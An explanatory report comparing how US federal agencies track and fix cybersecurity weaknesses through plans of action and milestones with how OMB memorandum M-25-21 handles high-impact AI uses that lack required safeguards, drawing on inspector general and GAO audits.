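# What federal cybersecurity backlogs predict about fixing noncompliant AI

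## How agencies track security weaknesses

A plan of action and milestones, or POAM, is a US federal agency's record of a known security weakness in its computer systems. It lists the weakness, the office responsible for fixing it, the steps and resources required, and the due date. Agencies have kept these records since 2001. Each large agency also has an inspector general (IG), an independent office inside the agency that conducts audits and investigations. The IGs and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, have repeatedly checked whether agencies carried out these plans.

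Since April 2026, agencies have had to follow minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI under memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that also sets the security reporting rules. An agency that promises to close a gap in an AI system is making much the same kind of promise it has made about servers and passwords for 25 years.

### Where the POAM came from

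The plan of action and milestones (POAM) began as an attachment to the budget. At the time, the Government Information Security Reform Act required agencies to review the security of their systems every year. In its instructions for the first reviews, OMB (2001) told agencies to follow up with a POAM to correct any weaknesses they found. The plans were due on October 31. Several agencies asked what a plan should look like, and OMB's director answered two weeks before the deadline with *Guidance for Preparing and Submitting Security Plans of Action and Milestones* (Daniels, 2001). It laid out a spreadsheet that agencies had to fill in for every program or system with a weakness and submit on diskette.

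Daniels intended agency managers to use the plans to track repairs, IGs to use them for follow-up work, and OMB to use them for oversight and for the budget. If a system appeared in the agency's budget papers, its POAM had to carry the same project identifier, and for every fix the agency had to state whether the money would come from existing funds or a new request. In principle, a budget examiner could then compare a funding request with the list of unfixed weaknesses, and OMB did use the first plans to set priorities for security funding in the fiscal 2003 budget. But Daniels also told agencies that the plans would not serve as funding requests. Nine of the ten sample weaknesses he attached listed the resources needed as "None" or "Minimal", so an agency that copied them would have given an examiner little useful information.

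Two of his rules are important for anyone studying POAMs later. Agencies were not allowed to change a weakness's original due date, so if a repair slipped, they had to record the new dates separately. They could also call a weakness "completed" only after they had fully resolved it and tested the fix. Every quarter, agencies had to report how many weaknesses they had fixed on time, how many were on track, how many were late and why, and how many were new. An agency that followed these rules would have produced a clear record of how often it met its original due dates.

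The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2008), required every agency to have "a process for planning, implementing, evaluating, and documenting remedial action" on security deficiencies. In 2003 OMB brought its existing POAMs and quarterly reports under that law and asked IGs to judge whether each agency's POAM process worked. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), now in force, repeats the clause word for word. Neither version of the clause mentions POAMs, which are OMB's way of carrying it out. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, the 2014 law also requires agency heads to fit security management into their budgetary planning, while the older text mentioned only strategic and operational planning. The addition is a small sign that agencies had not reliably tied security to their budgets on their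 own.

### One unpatched server

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, publishes a handbook on plans of action and milestones (POAMs) that is detailed enough to trace a hypothetical weakness from start to finish. Suppose that on March 2 a routine scan finds that a server in a claims-payment system lacks a security patch the vendor issued months earlier. The system's security officer, who handles its day-to-day security, opens a record. CMS asks for the root cause before the plan, so the officer investigates and learns that the server was missing from the patching team's inventory. The plan therefore has to fix the inventory as well as install the patch, or the server will miss the next patch too.

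| Field | What it holds | Entry for the server |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The problem, in words too general to help an attacker | Server lacks current security patches |
| Source | The scan, test or audit that found it | Vulnerability scan, March 2 |
| Severity | How much risk it poses | High |
| Owner | Who answers for the repair | Owner of the claims-payment system |
| Resources | Money and staff, and where they come from | Existing staff and funds |
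| Milestones | The steps, each with its own date | Correct the inventory (March 9); test the patch on a copy (March 16); install it (March 27); scan again (March 30) |
| Due date | The date for the whole repair | April 1 |
| Status | Where the repair stands | Draft, later ongoing |

The 2001 spreadsheet had no column for severity. At CMS, severity sets the deadline for fixing a weakness: 15 days if it is critical, 30 if high, 90 if moderate and 365 if low. The clock starts on the day somebody finds the weakness, even if the paperwork comes later, which is why the server's date is April 1. CMS gives "ensure that audit logs are periodically reviewed" as an example of a bad milestone because it only restates the goal with a date attached. Its better version has four steps, the last of which is to follow up on whether the reviews are taking place.

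If testing shows that the patch breaks the claims software and the vendor needs until May to fix it, the repair will miss its April 1 date. The status then changes to "delayed", and the officer has to record a reason and a new estimated date, say May 15. The original date stays in the record. When the team installs the patch in May, the status becomes "pending verification". A cyber risk adviser gives the final sign-off on critical and high weaknesses. The security officer signs off on moderate and low ones, and the adviser spot-checks those closures. Penetration testers close the weaknesses they found after testing again, and auditors should review any item from their audit before it closes.

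Under the handbook, a new record can stay in draft until the tracking software moves it to "ongoing" 30 days after its creation. Only then does it become reportable to OMB, with a due date that nobody may change. If staff left the server's record in draft until then, it would become reportable on the day the fix was due. The fix for a critical weakness could already be two weeks late.

The agency knowingly ran the server without its patch from March 2 until the middle of May. The POAM exists to allow this. Before a federal system goes into service, a senior manager called the authorizing official is supposed to authorize its operation in writing and take responsibility for the risk. Shutting down claims payments over one missing patch would usually do more harm than the missing patch itself, so the official lets the system run on the basis of a plan to repair it. One of Daniels's samples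 describes a system already operating without written authorization and sets a deadline of December 30, 2001 for the agency to obtain it.

A POAM does not protect a system by itself, because recording a weakness does not make it harder to exploit. Protection comes from the eventual repair and any stopgap safeguards in the meantime. CMS requires such safeguards for weaknesses that government auditors find. The authorizing official can also sign a risk acceptance, a decision to keep operating with the known weakness, though CMS describes this as rare.

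### Who does what

The system owner and the security officer write the plan and oversee the repairs until they are finished. Above them, the agency's chief information officer runs the security program and must report to the agency head every year on how well it works, including the progress of repairs.

The IG is outside the program and must evaluate the agency's security every year under the U.S. Code, or choose an outside auditor to do it. The evaluation includes testing a representative subset of the agency's systems. GAO does similar evaluations across the government and reports to Congress periodically. GAO took an early interest in POAMs, recommending in 2002 that Congress receive information on agencies' corrective action plans.

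OMB sets policy and oversees compliance, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles the operational side. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies. When a threat is serious enough, the secretary can also issue emergency directives to take any lawful action on a system. OMB can revise or repeal a binding directive that departs from its policies. The directives directly affect how agencies use POAMs. In August 2026 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, reissued its security guide, *Managing Enterprise Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), with its table on when a weakness needs a POAM aligned to CISA's directive 26-04.

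### The yearly grade

The IG's annual evaluation ends in a grade. The current scheme, in CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), has 20 core metrics, which IGs score every year, and five supplemental ones. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) shows evaluators using the same set for fiscal 2026 (OIG stands for office of inspector general). Each metric gets one of five maturity levels:

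1. Ad hoc: the agency has no formal policies and reacts to events.
2. Defined: it has policies on paper but does not follow them consistently.
3. Consistently implemented: it follows them but lacks measures of whether they work.
4. Managed and measurable: it collects such measures across the organization and acts on them.
5. Optimized: the policies are routine, and the agency keeps updating them as threats and technology change.

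The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) regards level 4 as effective security. Inspectors general average the scores without automatic rounding and then use their judgment, so a score below 4 can pass. In the metrics' worked example, an imaginary agency passes with an average of 3.6 on one group of core metrics but fails with 3.4 on another. But NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025), on the National Archives, treats level 4 as a plain requirement.

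Most agencies are rated below level 4, the threshold for an effective security program. The National Archives and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) were both at level 2 for fiscal 2025, with OPM averaging 2.49 in its Office of Inspector General (OIG)'s *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025). The Department of Housing and Urban Development reached level 3, according to its OIG. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did better, with level 4 on 19 of 25 metrics in EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026). Comparable government-wide figures are older. GAO found that inspectors general had judged the programs of 15 of 23 civilian agencies not effective in fiscal 2022, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov.

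These grades measure an agency's security processes. An agency at level 3 follows its own procedures, including those for POAMs, but cannot show that they work. OMB asks IGs to consider progress on old audit recommendations, but a score of 2.49 doesn't measure how many servers were patched. Finding that out requires the audits that pulled individual records and checked whether the fixes were made.

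### POAMs and planned corrective actions

Some of those audits looked instead at the promises agencies make when an IG or GAO recommends a change. The agency replies with what it will do and by when. The Internal Revenue Service calls each promised fix a planned corrective action, or PCA, and other agencies have close equivalents. For example, the National Archives IG gave management 30 days to send planned corrective actions and expected completion dates for each recommendation in the 2025 audit.

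Agencies use a PCA to respond to an auditor and a POAM to address a weakness, whoever found it. A POAM usually covers a single system. One discovery can lead to both. If IG auditors had found the unpatched server, they might have recommended that the agency repair its patching process everywhere, which would call for a PCA, and the server itself would still need a POAM. NARA OIG lists missing patches among the weaknesses that keep recurring at the Archives. CMS requires a POAM as soon as a draft audit report exists, even if CMS disputes the finding.

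PCAs and POAMs also differ as evidence of whether agencies fix what they promise to fix. With a PCA, an outside auditor knows what the agency promised and can check it. Auditors at the Archives started fiscal 2025 with 28 open recommendations from earlier years, judged that the agency had dealt with eight, and left the other 20 open. But PCAs cover only what auditors chose to examine. POAMs cover much more, including the results of every scan, and agency staff can close many of them without outside review. Both record a commitment with a date, and the agency keeps running the system in the meantime.

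## What federal rules require when an AI system falls short

An agency can run an unpatched server for months as long as it has a plan of action and milestones (POAM) and an official who accepts the risk. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued on April 3, 2025, is much stricter about AI. If a high-impact use of AI lacks a required safeguard, the agency must stop using it unless it can waive the safeguard, run the use as a pilot or show that the use isn't high-impact.

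Nearly every executive agency has to follow M-25-21. Other policies govern AI inside national security systems, and the intelligence agencies need not adopt the safeguards. M-25-21 applies to the AI function, not the whole computer system around it. If a claims-payment system has one AI feature, M-25-21 governs that feature, while the security rules, including those on POAMs, still govern the system.

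### Which uses count as high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit, jobs and government services, human health, critical infrastructure, and the government's valuable or sensitive assets. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. But the AI must substantially influence that decision, and OMB doesn't define how much influence makes its output a principal basis.

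OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for any of 15 listed purposes, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa and asylum applicants, hiring and firing federal staff, and detecting fraud against government services. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The chief AI officer can overrule that determination at any time.

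OMB was less clear about who sees these determinations. The body of the memo requires chief AI officers to provide them if OMB asks, but the table of deadlines at the back requires agencies to report them every year. Agencies must also publish a summary of each one with the reasons for it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies a form and a date for reporting waivers, but neither for determinations.

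### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must do seven things:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects real use, and prepare plans to reduce the risks. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can query the service and study the answers.
2. Write an impact assessment. It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer who had no part in developing the AI comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
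3. Monitor the AI after deployment for harm and for changes in the system, its data or the way staff use it.
4. Train the people who operate it, on that particular system.
5. Keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal when an AI-enabled decision hurts them.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, and use it in decisions about the AI.

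OMB qualified several of these practices. Agencies must test and review a deployed system "where feasible", install a fail-safe "when practicable" and offer appeals "when appropriate". An agency can check whether a server has its patch, but whether an AI system lacks a required appeals process depends partly on whether someone at the agency thinks an appeal is appropriate, and OMB doesn't ask that person to write the judgment down. An agency can therefore decide that part of a practice doesn't apply without granting a waiver.

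### What an agency can do about a shortfall

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met the practices. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." OMB didn't define "safely" or set a deadline for discontinuing use. Under Vought's cover letter, agencies need a plan to discontinue a poorly performing system until they have taken action to comply, and they must stop using it permanently if they can't properly reduce the risk. M-25-21 has no procedure for requesting an extension, though FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that several agencies still had practices to finish when the deadline passed.

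Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims that look fraudulent. It has tested the model, trained its staff and set up appeals, but nobody outside the development team has reviewed the impact assessment. The agency can finish the review, switch the model off, or use one of three lawful ways to keep it running without the review.

The agency's chief AI officer could waive the review. The officer would have to find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Running out of time isn't a ground on its own. The officer can't delegate the decision downward, and must recertify the waiver every year and reassess it if the AI or its use changes significantly. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30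 days, with its scope, justification and evidence, and must also publish a summary. If the agency has withheld the use itself from the public, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

None of this obliges the agency to carry out the review later. A waiver has no final expiry date, and the agency doesn't have to submit a plan for reaching compliance, so a waiver resembles a risk acceptance more than a POAM. Few agencies have used one. The Energy Department's is odd because, according to FedScoop, it waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that it had also classed as not high-impact.

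The agency could also run the model as a pilot. Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and centrally tracks them. People who deal with the AI should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency should apply the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum for how many people a pilot can cover or how long it can run. The fraud model already screens everybody's claims, so the agency would have to cut it back to a small trial. Agencies have to answer the risk questions in OMB's yearly inventory only for fully deployed uses, so the inventory would also no longer show the missing review.

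The agency could instead determine that the fraud model isn't high-impact. It might argue that a flag only prompts a caseworker to look at a claim, and that the caseworker bases the decision on their own findings. If the argument holds, the minimum practices no longer apply to the model, including those the agency has already met. This takes less formal justification than a waiver, because the agency must give the chief AI officer a written explanation but needs no risk assessment or yearly renewal. The determination may also be correct, since the definition excludes AI that plays a minor part in a decision.

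### The extensions of 2024

Agencies could once ask for more time to comply. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 OMB memorandum known as M-24-10, required agencies to stop using "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI that didn't comply by December 1, 2024. But an agency could ask OMB to extend the deadline for a particular use by up to one year, with no renewals. OMB later replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and merged the two categories into high-impact AI.

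A request for an extension had to explain why the agency couldn't comply in time, what it was doing meanwhile to limit the risks, and how it would put the full set of practices in place. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) set October 15 as the deadline for requests. The request resembled a plan of action and milestones (POAM) for AI, with a known shortfall, stopgap measures, a plan and an end date. It was stricter in one respect, because someone outside the agency had to approve the extra time.

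The number of extensions is uncertain. *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*, an article in the trade outlet MeriTalk, reports that 206 of the 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the 2024 inventory (91%) received one. *AI in Action* (2024), a page by the federal Chief Information Officers Council, mentions extensions only "in select cases" and gives no count. It also reports that by mid-December 2024 agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. The two sources could both be right, because a use that lacked even one required practice still needed an extension. If MeriTalk is right, most of the government's riskiest AI was allowed to operate before it fully complied, much like systems with open POAMs.

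Nobody found out how well those promises worked, because OMB rescinded M-24-10 in April 2025, and the longest extensions would have run to December 2025. The new deadline of April 2026 gave agencies more time than any extension would have, and they no longer needed an OMB-approved plan.

M-24-10 and M-25-21 allow waivers on the same two grounds, word for word, so the texts don't support the argument in Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that M-25-21 made waivers easier to get. OMB did loosen other requirements. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could determine that a presumed use was exempt, and the officer had to document a risk assessment first and tell OMB within 30 days. Langevin also notes that M-25-21 added a general exemption for pilots and lets any uninvolved reviewer inside the agency do the independent evaluation, which used to fall to the chief AI officer or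 an advisory board.

### What the AI rules leave untracked

Chief AI officers have to keep central records of high-impact uses, determinations, waivers and pilots, but OMB doesn't ask them to list shortfalls. In the yearly inventory, an agency answers nine risk questions about each deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple choice, such as whether the agency has completed an impact assessment. In the other two, the agency describes the potential impacts and checks off the ways it has consulted users and the public.

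For the fraud model, the inventory could show that the independent review hadn't happened. It has no field for who will complete the review, the due date, or the document that will prove it was done. Each use has a contact address, but agencies can replace it with a general one in the public version. Comparing answers from year to year would show that a gap had closed, though not whether the agency had planned the work or how late it was.

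Existing security records don't fill this gap. OMB made accepting AI risk a separate process from authorizing computer systems, and agencies have to do both, so an AI system may need one signature for its security and another for its AI risk. The inventory includes whether an AI use has an authorization to operate and for which system, so an agency could match its AI uses to its POAMs. But a missing appeals process isn't a security weakness, so the ordinary security process wouldn't necessarily catch it.

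The outside check is weaker too. The independent reviewer works for the agency and sends comments on the impact assessment to the official who accepts the risk, but that official can sign despite them. OMB told agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept AI risk, and encouraged them to choose people accountable for the results of the program using the AI. Those people know the work best, but they also have the most to lose if the AI stops. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), one AI leader told the department's IG that staff had read the guidance as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", according to the trade publication U.S. Medicine. IGs can examine agencies' use of AI, as the VA's IG was doing, but M-25-21 doesn't require them to evaluate it every year, whereas FISMA requires yearly security evaluations.

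| | Security weakness with a POAM | AI shortfall under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to keep operating | Yes, if the authorizing official accepts the risk | No, unless the agency has a waiver, a certified pilot or a determination that the use isn't high-impact |
| Unit tracked | Each weakness | Each AI use; each waiver |
| Deadline | One for each weakness; at CMS, 15 to 365 days depending on severity | April 3, 2026 for all existing high-impact uses |
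| Who closes it | At CMS, the security officer or a cyber risk adviser | OMB names nobody |
| Who checks | The IG, every year, on a subset of systems | A reviewer inside the agency; OMB, if it asks |
| Consequence of failure | The agency records a delay and a new estimated date | The agency must discontinue the AI function |

The AI rules are harsher on paper than the cybersecurity rules, but they discourage honest reporting. An agency that opens a POAM admits a problem and keeps its system, while one that records an AI shortfall after the deadline admits that it should have switched the AI off. The official responsible for the fraud model therefore has a strong reason to call the review done, or to reconsider whether the model is high-impact, before anyone records that the review is missing.

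OMB had a case for drawing the line there. An agency that can keep a system running under a plan to fix it may do so for years, and agencies had the year before April 2026 to make repairs. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out to FedScoop that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024, under the earlier memo. He called that "a pretty decent runway even for government agencies." M-25-21 doesn't require an agency to keep a list of shortfalls before it deploys an AI system or while the system is off, but nothing in the memo prevents it from keeping one.

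### What agencies plan to do with noncompliant AI

Each agency that uses AI had to publish a compliance plan by the end of September 2025. OMB (2025) asked each agency to explain in its plan how it would document and validate the seven practices, keep noncompliant high-impact AI from reaching the public, and terminate AI that didn't comply, but didn't ask how the agency would repair that AI.

Some agencies commit to more than others in their answers. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, printed OMB's questions above its replies. When asked how it would validate the practices, it described how it would issue waivers. Its answer on terminating noncompliant AI promised incident response plans with "remediation actions", a way for people to seek redress, and regular reviews of both, but named no steps for shutting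 anything down. The agency is small, had no AI deployed to the public and was still writing its AI policy, so it may have had little to describe.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had much more at stake. It reported 271 AI uses in fiscal 2024 and expected nearly twice as many the next year. In its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), HHS promised that a division unable to bring a tool into compliance by the April deadline would stop using it until it complied. Before the deadline, HHS would work with divisions to fix doubtful uses, possibly by asking vendors for better documentation or testing. HHS took much of this wording from the rescinded M-24-10. The acting chief AI officer would decide whether to waive, pause or halt each problem use. A pause "until necessary risk management mitigations have been taken" implies a repair, but HHS didn't say who would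 write the repair plan or when the pause would end.

The *U.S. Department of the Treasury Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) sets out four steps for a noncompliant system: suspend access, halt operations, secure the data and "initiate remediation". The plan commits Treasury to repairs after the shutdown but gives no owner, date or test for them, although the IRS, which is part of Treasury, already tracks planned corrective actions. Treasury didn't expect to need any waivers.

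The plan closest to corrective-action tracking is OPM's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). A program office that can't meet a practice asks the agency's AI governance board for a waiver, submitting a justification, a risk assessment, proposed mitigations and "a timeline for achieving full compliance, if applicable". The board can attach conditions to its approval, and the waiver goes into the AI inventory. These rules add the compliance date and some of the corrective plan that OMB left out. But they also let an office cite technical or operational constraints, which sounds easier than showing that a practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver with a timeline is in effect the old extension, except that OPM approves it itself.

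If OPM finds a system noncompliant, the board may suspend its authorization to operate and start decommissioning it, which means revoking access, archiving data and updating the inventory. The board also works with the program office to find root causes and prevent a repeat, as CMS requires for its POAMs. Because the authorization covers a whole system, suspending it could take more than the AI out of service.

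Other agencies have focused on the paperwork that comes before a shortfall. FedScoop reports that the Labor Department keeps an impact assessment form for its AI uses in a secure repository and reviews it continually. The Department of Homeland Security tracks waivers in its AI inventory and re-evaluates them yearly, according to Langevin. Some smaller agencies, such as the Export-Import Bank, reported no high-impact AI. EPA's *Super Intelligence Compliance Plan & Strategy* uses the administration's new term for AI but is still based on M-25-21.

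### Corrective duties outside the agencies

The EU AI Act makes the company that supplies an AI system responsible for correcting it. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors. The 2024 Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

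## How a weakness gets onto the list, and what is missed

An agency can plan a repair only for a weakness that somebody has found and recorded. A weakness may be missing from the POAM because nobody looked in the right place, or because somebody found it but didn't record it. The POAM looks the same in both cases. More searching helps with the first problem, but to fix the second, the agency has to make somebody responsible for recording each finding.

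### Where entries come from

Many findings come from a system's own staff, who check its safeguards against a standard list. They know the system better than any outsider and can look at all of it. But they would also have to fix any weaknesses they report and explain the delays, which gives them a reason to mark a doubtful safeguard as satisfactory.

An independent assessor doesn't have that conflict. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards, wants assessors to have no stake in developing, operating or managing the system. Independent assessors are scarce, though, so some systems never get one, and agencies miss what an assessor would have found there.

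Vulnerability scanners check machines against a catalog of known flaws. They can cover thousands of machines, but only those that someone has set them to scan. If the scanning team had relied on the same faulty inventory as the patching team, the March 2 scan would have skipped the unpatched server in the claims-payment system, and nobody would have opened a POAM. Scanners also need a login to check a machine from the inside. Without one, they check only what the machine exposes to the network and can miss outdated software.

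Auditors choose which systems to test, but they test only some each year, and they often report patterns. If they find, for example, that many devices don't follow the agency's standard settings, agency staff still have to identify the devices and open the records.

Penetration testers try to break in. They find fewer weaknesses than a scanner does, but they prove that each one works. Their findings can still be lost after they hand over the report. The Defense Department's IG examined this in a March 2020 follow-up audit, DODIG-2020-067. The department's red teams attack its own networks as a foreign adversary would. The IG had audited them in 2012 and went back to find out what had happened to the weaknesses they identified. Military commands and defense agencies hadn't consistently fixed the weaknesses or entered the unfixed ones into POAMs. These failures came after detection, since the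 red teams had already demonstrated the weaknesses to the people who owned the networks.

### The audit of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had trouble with several of these sources at once. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (July 2026) covers 24 major systems at 11 VA sites and in the department's cloud. The IG hired an accounting firm, CliftonLarsonAllen, to do the audit.

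The people who carried out VA's continuing self-assessments weren't independent of the systems they assessed. VA also had an independent team, but each year it could assess only a small portion of the systems up for authorization. Officials who authorized the other systems were therefore accepting risks that only the systems' own staff had measured. The auditors also found that some security deficiencies never reached VA's POAMs.

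VA also didn't run thorough scans with logins on every system connected to its network, so it had no complete inventory of its vulnerabilities. It had matched about 95% of the network to particular systems, but many of the remaining devices were servers doing significant or critical work. At some medical centers and data centers, several VA organizations shared a network and hadn't settled who owned certain devices. Some equipment outside the technology office's control had significant vulnerabilities. A POAM needs an owner, so a weakness on a device without a settled owner is hard to enter.

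The auditors also saw progress on POAMs. They closed a 2024 recommendation that VA keep POAMs for all known weaknesses, and another that staff close items only with evidence of a sufficient repair, because they hadn't noted those problems in fiscal 2025. The first closure is hard to reconcile with their finding that some deficiencies were missing from POAMs, though perhaps few were. The evidence that VA didn't look everywhere for weaknesses is stronger than the evidence that it failed to record the ones it found.

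The firm made 19 recommendations, down from 23 the year before. It closed six and added two, so 17 of the 19 carried over, some reworded. The drop is little evidence that VA had fewer weaknesses, because one recommendation can cover a single missing procedure or many unpatched machines.

VA rejected all 19 recommendations. Deputy Secretary Paul Lawrence, who was also performing the chief information officer's duties, argued that the auditors had assessed security at a single point in time, while VA manages it continuously. He wrote that VA already had safeguards that served the same purpose as the recommendations, and that many of the improvements were under way. He denied that NIST requires an independent check of every safeguard before an official authorizes a system, and said agencies may fit their assessments to the risk. He also said VA met or exceeded every threshold for scans with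 logins, but still wanted to improve.

The auditors agreed with Lawrence that assessments should be fitted to risk. They objected to who did the assessments and how few systems the independent team reached, and VA had given them no evidence that the team was concentrating on the riskiest systems. Several of the safeguards Lawrence cited weren't in place in fiscal 2025, and the auditors couldn't evaluate safeguards that were only planned. They also used VA's own data to dispute his claim that its recovery planning was sound, noting that 43% of systems hadn't completed their yearly contingency test. They conceded that a single scan can't show how long a flaw has been on a network, but some of the flaws they found had been publicly known for a long time, and attackers had already used some of them elsewhere.

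VA's own goals support the auditors' main point. For fiscal 2026, VA set a target of an independent assessment for every reportable system that comes up for authorization, which it wouldn't need if its coverage were already adequate.

VA also set other milestones of its own, and the IG's contractor will check the open recommendations again in the fiscal 2026 audit.

Lawrence also reported that VA had cut the number of POAMs more than a year old by 93%. VA may have repaired many of the weaknesses or closed old records for other reasons, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between the two. A shrinking list is a good sign only if the agency is still finding and recording new weaknesses at the same rate.

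### AI uses missing from the inventory

Before an agency can record an AI shortfall, somebody has to know that the agency uses the AI, recognize the use as high-impact, and check it against the seven minimum practices in M-25-21. No scanner does this, so people have to do it, mostly those who run the AI.

The IRS has had trouble with the first step. It reported 10 AI uses in August 2022 and had 126 in its inventory by June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February 2024, it reported 30 active and 38 planned projects, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. Some of the growth may not be new AI. IRS officials told GAO that the definition of AI kept changing because government-wide guidance had used different ones. A broader definition lengthens the list even when the agency deploys nothing new.

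GAO tested the June 2025 inventory by checking the entries, reading other documents and interviewing officials responsible for AI that seemed to be missing. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the AI would benefit the agency. IRS officials said the agency had contracted for several AI-enabled tools to help build criminal cases, but the inventory omitted them. OMB presumes that AI used to identify criminal suspects is high-impact, so the IRS may have left out the kind of AI for which the minimum practices matter most. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including quality checks on inventory entries and clearer internal instructions about what to report. It will have fewer people to carry them out, because the group that produces the inventory lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

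The public inventory omits 65 of the 126 uses because they were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development. The remaining 61 match FedScoop's count of IRS uses in the inventory Treasury published in January 2026. At least 16 of those involve information technology work, and Treasury labeled only one of them high-impact. That may be correct, since a tool that helps staff maintain software is rarely used to decide anything about a taxpayer. Readers of the inventory can't check, because only the agency knows how staff use the output.

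*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September 2026 TIGTA report on how the IRS had tested the data for its AI. One of five cases had documents setting out the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documents. Managers told TIGTA that they had done the checks but hadn't made it a priority to document them or to set standard procedures. They may well have done the checks, but without documents an auditor can't tell an unrecorded test from one that never happened, and the next team can't repeat the test.

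*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the IRS had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them more than five months after OMB's April deadline. IRS policy calls for central tracking of AI uses and independent review of every high-impact one.

The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI uses by November 2026. TIGTA obtained a date because the IRS answers audit recommendations with planned corrective actions. The IRS now has a fix to track, as it would for a security weakness, but it has no permission to keep the AI running in the meantime unless a waiver or a certified pilot covers it.

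The Department of Agriculture (USDA) inspector general's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) compared the 82 operational AI uses in the department's 2024 inventory with its security records. Seventy-three had no authorization to operate and no record in the tool where USDA keeps its security assessments. Agencies normally assess a system's security before authorizing it, so these uses had probably skipped the assessment that produces many of a system's first POAM entries. Two of the nine authorized uses lacked the required documents.

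USDA may also have had more than 82 AI uses. It builds its inventory by asking program staff once a year which AI they use, and the inspectors couldn't verify that the answers were complete. The inspectors also chose eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions and asked for the reviews showing how USDA had classified them. The chief information officer's office hadn't performed or documented those reviews. Because the inspectors picked the eight for their apparent risk, the result can't be projected to the other 74. But an agency that hasn't classified its uses can't know which of them need the seven practices, and the inspectors found that USDA had missed the April deadline for putting those practices in place.

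### Chat tools and other AI that nobody reports

Chat tools are particularly hard to inventory because staff can use one tool for many purposes. A clinician might ask a chatbot to shorten an email and, an hour later, ask it to summarize a patient's history before deciding on treatment. The agency can list the chatbot as one entry without knowing that clinicians use it when making treatment decisions.

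VA's IG warned in a January 2026 advisory that VA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of using generative AI chat tools in patient care. If a clinician notices that an AI summary has left out a drug allergy and simply corrects it, nobody else learns of the error or can see whether it keeps happening. FedScoop quotes the IG as saying that tracking would provide "a means to detect patterns" and could prevent patient safety events. It also reports that VA's AI leaders prioritized rapid access to the tools. The IG was concerned that, by emphasizing fewer barriers to innovation, they overlooked that staff were already using chat tools in high-impact ways.

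Agencies can search for AI use that staff haven't reported, much as they scan for vulnerabilities. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) recommended that the IRS search its network traffic logs for visits to outside generative AI sites and restrict further access. The IRS agreed. A log search would miss AI that runs on the agency's own machines, and it can't show why someone visited a chatbot.

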